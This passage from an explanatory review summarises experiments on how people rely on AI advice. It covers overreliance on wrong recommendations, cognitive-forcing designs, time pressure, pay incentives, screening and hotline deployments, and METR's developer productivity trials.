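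Both groups were nearly 40 percentage points less accurate when the advice was wrong. No group worked without advice, so the physicians might have made some of these mistakes anyway.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed both patients with wrong advice correctly | 28% | 17% |
| Diagnosed both incorrectly | 28% | 42% |

These shares imply that radiologists were right about half the time when the advice was wrong, and the other physicians about 38% of the time. Expertise therefore helped, but not enough to make wrong advice harmless. Two cases are too few to show whether overreliance is a stable personal trait. Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who got both patients wrong "susceptible", but if every radiologist had an even chance with each patient, a quarter would get both right and a quarter both wrong, which is close to what happened.

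Wrong advice was most harmful on X-rays where the problem was somewhere readers often overlook, such as behind the heart. Physicians were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so some seem to have had doubts that they didn't act on.

Chen and colleagues' tutoring experiment compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. After a short lesson on how to praise students, everyone judged whether tutors' comments were effective praise. GPT-4's advice was right in 16 of every 20 cases. The table shows the results when people saw only the AI's answer. The last row is calculated from the two above.

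| | Tutors | People recruited online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with AI | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Accepted right advice | 79.4% | 86.6% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The tutors accepted less of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect, but were no better at telling the two apart. Because the AI was usually right, they lost more correct answers by rejecting its advice than they gained. However, when working without AI, the tutors had done no better than the other group, and their average age was 22. The experiment may therefore show how people behave when they believe they are experts, rather than how much real skill helps.

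Seeing the advice also seems to have made both groups worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. When people worked alone, their answers matched about three-quarters of the AI's right answers and just over half of its wrong ones, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.63 for tutors and 0.67 for the others. Both d′ values fell to about 0.4 when people could see the AI's answers. Adding written reasons made people accept more of the advice, both right and wrong, as the persuasion view predicts, but didn't significantly change accuracy.

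### Paying people to be right

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could say that they didn't know. Some could get an answer from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that the model nearly always got wrong.

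In one experiment, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% without the AI to 3% with it. In the other four, it also fell sharply, though from lower starting points. Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, people who weren't paid for right answers got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it, so they must have given up some answers they would have got right alone. Only one experiment measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

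The last three experiments also tested the effect of financial incentives. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying they didn't know. The table covers the experiment in which people could ask for the AI's answer and every question came with a reminder of these payments.

| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
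|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 32% | 87% | 76% |

Paying participants helped a little. They asked the AI for help on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payment, and got more answers right. But under the payment rule, the average person with the AI would still have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about three cents for the average person without it. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

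Participants didn't know the AI was unreliable, so they could have been delegating to it sensibly, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue that its unreliability rules this out. Someone who expected the AI to be right 80% of the time would expect to gain six cents by accepting its answer and nothing by saying "I don't know". In the checking model, participants' estimate of p was far too high, and six questions gave them little chance to correct it.

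The experiments measure how people respond to wrong advice, not how useful typical AI advice is. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the same questions correctly. If people were advised by one of these models, fewer "I don't know" answers could be an improvement. The researchers haven't tested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right.

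AI advice doesn't always raise confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment in which people became less confident when advice labelled as coming from an AI contradicted their judgement, especially if they rejected the advice. Confidence may have risen on the film questions because people could see the AI's answer before settling on their own.

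The hotel-review experiment on performance pressure used larger sums. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct decision. For some reviews, they also lost 80 cents for a wrong one, and for others they earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds. The AI was right half the time. One group saw only its advice, another also saw highlighted words, and a third saw a short rationale written by ChatGPT.

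The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Under this threat, people who saw no explanation and people who saw written rationales gave up more of their own correct answers, and those with rationales also accepted less of the correct advice. But people who saw highlighting accepted more of the correct advice under the threat, and kept their own correct answers about as often as they did without it.

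The time limit did more harm, making people with written rationales significantly worse both at accepting right advice and at keeping their own right answers. They seem to have rushed, since participants used only about 20 of their 30 seconds on average.

Without the added pressure, written rationales improved people's use of advice in both respects, so they did more than persuade people to follow it. Adding the pressure removed most of this benefit.

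Payment can motivate people to look harder, but few people can recognise a fake hotel review even when they try hard. Payment should help more when people could find the error with a little effort. In the maze experiments, where this was the case, higher pay reduced overreliance. But payment doesn't guarantee that people will find the error. In an investment experiment by the University of Bayreuth (2026), one provider was always cheapest overall for the amount a person chose to invest, and participants earned more for better choices. Correct AI advice helped people, but biased advice could still strongly mislead them.

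### Distrust that doesn't reduce reliance

The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes tested whether disliking AI protects people from its bad advice, in three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. Antipov (2026) describes the experiments in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, a Russian news article. Most participants said they would rather get financial advice from a human. They then made a provisional investment with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount.

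People adjusted their investments about as much after AI advice as after human advice. In one experiment, those who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but AI advice didn't influence them any less. An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two similar experiments, one in which 138 people received advice over 32 rounds and another in which 578 people received it over 26. None of the three experiments tested whether the AI's advice was good, so they don't show whether distrust helped people spot bad advice.

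Similarly, radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment rated advice as worse when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnoses.

These results seem to conflict with Srinivasan and Thomason's finding that trust and reliance rise together, but their participants were rating one particular AI after seeing how often it was right. A person can dislike AI in general, perhaps because of its effect on jobs, and still find a specific recommendation sensible. Even ratings of a particular AI don't always predict reliance. In the hotel-review experiment, people who said they trusted the AI more were less likely to take its correct advice and more likely to keep their own correct answers.

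High trust doesn't guarantee influence either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations were about the same in all three groups. People may have had firmer views about giving to charity than about choosing an investment.

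## Experiments on decision speed and accuracy

Some researchers also want to protect people from wrong advice by slowing their decisions, for instance by hiding the AI's answer until they have given their own. Someone who sees the AI's answer straight away may accept it before working on the problem at all. Others argue that accepting advice quickly is a reasonable trade-off when the AI is usually right. An emergency doctor who takes good advice at once can see the next patient sooner. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of fraud software that analyses tens of thousands of invoices a day. Even if it flags only a small share, the experts who check the flagged invoices can't spend long on each.

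The two positions disagree about a price, which experiments can estimate:

time per extra correct answer = extra time per decision / rise in the share of correct answers

If a design adds 20 seconds to each decision and raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, people spend 20 / 0.05 = 400 seconds, or almost seven minutes, on each extra correct answer. Slowing people down is worthwhile if avoiding an error matters more to them than that time, as it would for a drug dose but not for a film recommendation.

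### Making people think before they accept

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate. In a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

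One forcing design asked people for their own answer before showing the advice. Another made them wait 30 seconds while the AI was supposedly processing the image. The third showed the advice only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with designs that showed the advice and explanation immediately, and with no AI.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
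| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of cases in which people removed the right ingredient, but they still did so far less often than people who had never seen the advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and together they made no measurable difference to accuracy across all meals.

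Accuracy rose when the AI's advice was wrong but stayed level overall, so it probably fell when the advice was right. The averages imply that people removed the right ingredient in about 72% of those cases with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. A five-point loss on right advice outweighs a 19-point gain on wrong advice if the AI is right more than about four times in five. With a more accurate AI, the same designs might have made people less accurate as well as slower, although the five-point difference could easily be chance.

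The researchers also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half and from 3% to 6% in the other half, though the smaller rise could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the gap between people who like thinking hard and people who don't. But both halves became much better at removing the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the warning depends on the harder part of the task, where hardly anyone succeeded.

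Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice. They were also slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), but the difference was not significant. Dislike was clear only among people who enjoy thinking, who rated forcing designs lower for both trust and preference, even though they benefited at least as much as the others. This is a little surprising. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people of all kinds preferred to avoid mental effort, so one might expect those who enjoy it least to object most.

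### What a slower answer buys under time pressure

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured both speed and accuracy. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. They had to use each alien's symptoms and its own set of rules to work out the best of several medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best medicine that worked but treated fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It explained each recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom that led to it, which participants could check against the rules.

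One group saw the advice with the puzzle. A second group answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got both arrangements, as well as puzzles with no help, in a random mix. A fourth group had no AI.

In the first experiment, 159 participants worked four five-minute shifts. In alternate shifts, the screen showed a countdown for the shift and another that recommended finishing each case within 60 seconds. People stayed quick after the timers disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without them. Overreliance in the table is the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people followed.

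| | Time per case | Score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1, with timers** | | | |
| No AI | 41 seconds | 0.59 | |
| Advice first | 39 seconds | 0.72 | 56% |
| Own answer first | 56 seconds | 0.75 | 42% |
| **Experiment 2, with timers** | | | |
| No AI | 44 seconds | 0.51 | |
| Advice first | 41 seconds | 0.74 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 55 seconds | 0.76 | 44% |
| **Experiment 2, without timers** | | | |
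| No AI | 86 seconds | 0.66 | |
| Advice first | 76 seconds | 0.77 | 41% |
| Own answer first | 79 seconds | 0.79 | 36% |

In the first experiment, answering first added 17 seconds per case and 0.03 to the score. That is 17 / 0.03 = 567 seconds, or about nine minutes, per extra correct answer. The difference in time was clearly real, but the difference in score was not significant. Judging from the reported standard errors, the true figure could be as low as three minutes, or answering first could fail to improve the score at all.

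Speed matters more when other patients are waiting. In a five-minute shift, a person who takes 39 seconds per case treats about 7.7 alien patients and earns 5.5 points, while a person who takes 56 seconds treats 5.4 and earns 4.0. The faster person also loses more points to poor treatment, about 2.2 compared with 1.3. Showing the advice first, which is faster, is better if untreated patients suffer as much as badly treated ones, and worse if the wrong medicine is more dangerous than a wait.

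Results in the second experiment were much the same under time pressure. Answering first took 14 seconds longer and raised the score by 0.02, which was again not significant and amounts to about 12 minutes per extra correct answer. This time the fall in overreliance was significant (p = 0.04). It improved accuracy so little partly because it applied only to the 40% of cases where the AI did not recommend the best medicine, so a 15-point fall changed about six answers in 100. In addition, half of the AI's poor recommendations were for medicines that worked, and a hurried person who accepted one of those lost only half a point.

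Without timers, answering before seeing the AI's advice took only about three seconds longer than having the advice from the start, a difference that could be due to chance. People who aren't in a hurry may work through the puzzle themselves even when the advice is already on the screen.

The best evidence in these experiments for quick acceptance comes from comparing people with and without timers. When people saw the AI's advice first, the timers saved 35 seconds per case and lowered the score by 0.03, or about 19 minutes saved per point lost. When people had no AI, the timers saved 42 seconds and lowered the score by 0.15, or less than five minutes saved per point lost. The AI seems to have greatly reduced how much hurrying lowered scores, even though the timers significantly increased overreliance among people who saw its advice first. The estimate for people without AI is rough because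 those groups were half as large.

People differed widely around these averages. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into a more and a less overreliant half. A person's half in the first ten minutes predicted their half in the next ten. The less overreliant half scored higher than both the AI and people without AI, while the more overreliant half never scored significantly higher than both. Some of this is true by definition, since people who follow fewer bad recommendations will usually score higher. But when the researchers divided people by their behaviour in the first ten minutes, the same pattern mostly held in the second ten.

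Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who would overrely, so a system would have to identify these people from how they work. The paper also reports that overreliant people answered faster, but the correlations (−0.04 and −0.02) are far too small to be as statistically significant as it states.

### Faster searching with a language model

In the alien experiments, the AI saved people some reasoning, but a language model can also save them the work of collecting information, which saves much more time. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on the language model GPT-3.5 that answered questions directly but gave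 no sources.

The language model cut the average time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On four easy pairs, accuracy was similar, at 95% with the model and 92% with the search engine. The researchers had chosen the fifth pair because the model often gave the wrong cargo space for one car, the Toyota 4Runner. On that pair, 47% of people with the model chose correctly, compared with 93% with the search engine.

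The 47% who chose correctly with the model were the 24 of 51 people who got a correct response from it, often because they had worded the question differently or asked for each measurement separately. The other 27 got a wrong response, and all of them chose wrongly. None of them caught the error or asked again. People rated the model's results as just as reliable as the search engine's, and liked using the model much more (4.41 against 3.10 out of 5).

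These figures allow a rough estimate of when the time saved stops being worth it. Assume that people do equally well with either tool when the model is right, and that they never catch its errors. Each wrong response then turns a 93% chance of choosing correctly into none. The model saves 1.8 minutes per choice, so it stops being worthwhile when

share of wrong responses = 1.8 / (0.93 × loss from a wrong choice, in minutes)

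| Loss from a wrong choice | Share of wrong responses at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 39% |
| 10 minutes | 19% |
| 1 hour | 3% |
| 1 working day (8 hours) | 0.4% |

A model that is wrong one time in ten is worth using to settle an argument about car sizes, but it is far too unreliable for choosing a fleet of delivery vehicles. Even one wrong response in 100 would be too many for the fleet buyer if a bad purchase wasted more than about three hours.

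The researchers ran these experiments in spring 2023, and current models make far fewer errors of this kind. Fewer errors make quick acceptance more attractive but don't change the thresholds in the table, which depend on the time saved and the share of errors people catch. Many current chatbots also search the web and link to their sources, and people who open the links could catch a larger share of errors.

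A second experiment tested a simple way to catch errors, using GPT-3, an older model that output a probability for each number it wrote. Of the 120 participants, some saw improbable numbers highlighted in red, some saw probable numbers highlighted in green as well, and the rest saw plain text. On a pair that the model tended to get wrong, accuracy was 26% with plain text, 53% with red highlighting and 58% with both colours.

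The highlighting worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who first asked the model to compare the two cars directly, 2 of 19 with plain text asked a useful follow-up question on that pair. With highlighting, 15 of 31 did, compared with 5 of 24 on an earlier pair that the model got right. People therefore spent most of the extra effort where it was needed, although those who saw both colours were slightly slower on the easy pairs.

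The test conditions were favorable. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the difficult pair, so anyone who asked again could get a correct response. Real models may repeat their mistakes, and they can assign high probability to wrong figures.

### Whether more time helps people reject wrong advice

The simplest way to slow people down is to give them more time after they see the advice. Rastogi and colleagues had 47 people predict whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. Participants got 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed the AI's correct prediction so that people who had learned the task in training would have a reason to disagree.

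People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time with either time limit, so extra time didn't simply make them more likely to disagree. The size of the effect is uncertain because each percentage comes from only 94 decisions, and the range of plausible effects runs from almost none to nearly twice the best estimate.

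Planted errors also make extra time look more effective than it would be if errors were rarer. With 15 more seconds per decision, people caught an additional 19% of the planted errors, or one more error for every 79 seconds of extra time. If such errors occurred in only one decision out of ten, and people spent the extra time on all ten, catching each additional error would take about 13 minutes.

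More time can also have the opposite effect. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants gave an initial answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. Those given more time for their final decision were more likely to follow the AI, though they generally kept their first answers. The effect of having more time for the first answer depended on the task.

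These results fit together if time helps people move away from the answer they started with. Rastogi and colleagues' participants saw the AI's answer immediately, and more time helped them reject it. In Cao and colleagues' study, participants started from their own answer and were helped by more time to give it up. Psychologists call the influence of a starting point anchoring. If anchoring explains both results, a tight deadline after people have answered for themselves will make them more likely to keep their first answer, whether it is right or wrong.

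Another weakness of asking for an answer first is that a pathologist's own estimate may be wrong in the same way as the AI's, and the advice then seems to confirm it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) examines this false confirmation, which the two-answer measures of reliance leave out.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also studied professionals under time pressure, in pathology. Time pressure clearly worsened their performance without AI, and the decline was less evident with AI. But time pressure also led participants to shift their judgments further towards the AI's output. When that output was wrong and misled them, their performance fell by more than time pressure alone would explain. As in the alien experiment, AI advice reduced the harm from time pressure on average but increased it when the AI was wrong.

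The AI's speed may matter too. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, had 17 people identify targets from a simulated drone, with about two and a half seconds for each. When the AI's cue was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time with a fast AI and 61.1% with a slow one. The delay may have let them look for themselves first. However, the slow AI was also more accurate, so the experiment can't show that the delay made the difference.

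### Explanations that speed up acceptance

An explanation can change how quickly people accept advice, even when they have no time limit. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. Local explanations point to what matters in the image at hand, such as a suspicious region, while global ones show how the AI reaches its diagnoses more generally. The researchers measured how quickly physicians sided with or against the advice, which they call simple trust.

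Physicians placed greater simple trust in local explanations, whether the advice was right or wrong (p = 0.048). Local explanations therefore saved time, but a faster decision did not show that the physician had recognised good advice. The kind of explanation also affected diagnostic accuracy, but had no detectable effect on how confident physicians felt or how useful they found the AI.

### Spending time where the AI is weakest

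When the AI is usually right, slowing people down on every decision wastes most of the added time. Rastogi and colleagues therefore worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time among decisions. They assumed that extra time makes people more accurate when the AI's confidence is low and less accurate when it is high, because they may talk themselves out of good advice. Under that assumption, the best policy is to allow the minimum time for high-confidence cases and use the remaining time for the others.

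In an experiment using the same student task, 479 people had 25 seconds to decide when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. They saw ten facts about each student, including three that the AI didn't have.

| | All cases | AI wrong, with low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds for every case | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, long and short times at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
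| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, and people saw whether confidence was low or high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Dividing the time this way had no effect unless people also saw the AI's confidence, and then it helped only when the AI was unsure and wrong. Even in those cases, they did much worse than people who had never seen the AI's advice. The experiment had no group that saw the confidence labels without the special timing, so the labels alone may explain the improvement.

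The assumption about high-confidence cases also seems to have failed. People with only 10 seconds agreed with the AI in 84% of those cases, compared with about 88% for people who had more time on average. The researchers suggest that getting extra time only when the AI was unsure made it seem worse than it was.

A system could also slow down only the people who need it. In an exploratory analysis of Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, overreliant people solving hard puzzles under time pressure scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Less overreliant people scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. But varying the help can change how much people rely on it. Without timers, people overrelied more on immediate advice when they got it on only some puzzles than when they got it on all of them.

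Pay can direct effort in a similar way. In the image experiment, Holstein and colleagues paid bonuses for correct answers that participants chose themselves. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, so time spent thinking reduced the number they could finish. The last column shows the average number of images multiplied by the average accuracy.

| | Images completed | Accuracy | Correct answers |
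|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 25.4 | 64.3% | 16.3 |
| Bonus on every image | 26.9 | 63.2% | 17.0 |
| Bonus only when the AI's confidence was low | 23.6 | 65.3% | 15.4 |

The most accurate group completed the fewest images, so it gave the fewest correct answers. Its members also reported more mental effort, which accounted for about a quarter of the drop in completed images.

The group with a bonus on every image was the fastest, perhaps because many of its members chose to answer for themselves and then gave the AI's answer. They did this in 45% of cases, compared with 17% under ordinary pay. Some surely agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did it for the money. The targeted bonus is the better scheme if someone will eventually classify all 30 images, but the worst of the three if the images left after five minutes are never classified.

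## Speed and accuracy at work

The image experiment ended after five minutes, and nobody had to deal with the remaining images. At work, someone usually has to handle unfinished cases later, and a mistake can harm a patient or a child. People also often have information about a case that the AI doesn't have.

Workplace studies seldom measure both time and accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies, of which 121 reported positive results. But many took place under controlled conditions, and most measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Only nine of the 73 diagnostic studies with a quantifiable outcome used time or efficiency as their main measure.

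### Breast cancer screening

A Swedish trial measured both speed and accuracy. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results, which cover 105,934 women. The researchers randomly assigned half the women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, commercial software first rated each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist then read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

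The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

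The 12% drop in interval cancers, which made headlines, could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show only that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse than standard screening, and they did.

An earlier analysis of the trial, which ecancer describes, found that AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Most of this probably came from dropping second readings. If nine in ten mammograms are read once instead of twice, the number of readings falls by 45%.

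The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Together with the rates of interval cancer, it implies that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a rise of nearly 30%. This is in line with the 29% that ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) mentions from an earlier analysis. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up can't show how many.

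The Swedish programme saved time by changing how many radiologists read each mammogram, so they didn't have to get better at spotting the software's mistakes. It gave the riskiest cases a second reader, whereas Rastogi and colleagues had given one person more time on uncertain cases in the laboratory and gained little. The trial compared the whole arrangement with screening without AI, so it can't show whether anything the software displayed helped radiologists judge its ratings.

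### Radiologists and results without reasons

AI can also add to the workload. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for more than 500 hours over ten months, and recorded over 1,000 cases. The radiologists' three departments used different AI tools to diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and estimate children's bone age. None of the tools explained its results.

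The radiologists formed their own view before they looked at the AI's result. In all three departments, the AI's result often differed from their view, and they became less certain because they couldn't tell why.

Only the lung department regularly used the results. Its software circled spots on a CT scan that might be nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. It often circled places that the radiologists hadn't marked, and it missed some that they had. The radiologists then zoomed in on the spot, scrolled through the neighbouring images, adjusted the contrast and looked at the patient's older scans. One radiologist investigated three unexpected circles, accepted two and rejected the third. Another recognised two circled spots as normal parts of the bones.

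These checks took extra time in a department already under pressure to work quickly. One radiologist said the software was "worth the extra time in my mind". In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much thought.

Seniority and attitudes to AI don't seem to explain the difference, since Lebovitz and colleagues found that junior and senior radiologists used the tools similarly and that attitudes were alike across departments. The scans themselves may matter more. A CT scan has many thin slices that a radiologist can view at different settings, so it offers more ways to investigate a suspicious spot than a single X-ray does. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. The circle didn't explain the AI's verdict, but it showed the radiologist where in the scan to find the evidence.

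Watching the radiologists work could show how they reached a decision, but not whether their final diagnoses were more accurate. They may also have been unusually careful, since they were often explaining their reasoning to students while a researcher took notes.

The Swedish software saved time because it replaced a second reading. The lung software was used after a complete reading, so it could only add work, but its users hoped it would improve accuracy.

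### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how experienced workers handle wrong advice on real cases. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them software that uses official records about the people involved to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The workers see the score but no explanation of it. They need a supervisor's approval not to investigate if the software predicts a high enough risk that the county will place a child outside the home.

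The county later found that the software had miscalculated some of its inputs, in part because database searches had wrongly returned zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

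De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that the workers' decisions changed markedly after the software arrived, so the workers weren't ignoring it altogether. If they had been, the same pattern would have appeared, because their own judgement would agree with correct scores more often than with wrong ones.

The workers also had information that most laboratory participants lack. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. If the software counted a family's earlier contact with child welfare as zero, the worker could still see that contact in the records. Their success supports the view that independent evidence helps people catch errors.

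The evidence is limited because the errors were not randomly assigned and most were small. A score also counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs, so a "wrong" score could still have been right about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied which reports the workers passed on for investigation, but not how long the decisions took.

### Felt and measured speed in software

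A 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests that software developers can misjudge how much AI helps them, even though they can usually test whether AI-written code works. According to the trial's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random whether the developers could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the language models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

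Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. In a later report, METR (2026) notes that the developers had overestimated the time AI saved them by an average of 40 percentage points. For example, a task that would take an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developers would think it had taken less than 50.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give these estimates:

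| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten of the original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point towards a gain, but both intervals include no change. Becker and colleagues consider the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

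The missing tasks can change the result substantially. Suppose a developer has nine ten-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. If she keeps the 20-hour task out of the experiment, the researchers will find no saving. Over all ten tasks, AI would cut her time by 16%, from 110 hours to 92.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found some support for this concern. AI made developers an estimated 6% faster across all tasks and 12% faster on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers may therefore know roughly where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much. The experiment's lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also kept some people and tasks out.

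Self-reported gains are much larger. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers about the value of their work were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

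METR gives reasons to doubt even the estimates of value. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Respondents may also have been unusually keen on AI, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

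Records of people's work with AI can also exaggerate its benefits. METR (2026) estimated from the logs of seven of its technical staff that an AI coding agent had made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times faster. The researcher who did the analysis treats these figures as a rough upper limit, partly because a tenfold speedup on the tasks people choose to give to AI doesn't make their work as a whole ten times as valuable.

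METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the newest experiment, avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This suggests that better models save skilled people considerable time, but no participants worked without AI.

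As of late 2026, experienced developers probably work faster with AI, but METR has no reliable estimate of how much faster. The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is not a current figure. The warning that developers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up is less likely to be out of date, because they have to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI, and that becomes harder as they do less work without it.

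### Time saved in producing, time spent on checking

People may overestimate the time AI saves because they think of the writing it spares them and forget the checking it adds. In simple terms,

net time saved = time saved in producing − time spent checking − (share of outputs that need repair × time per repair)

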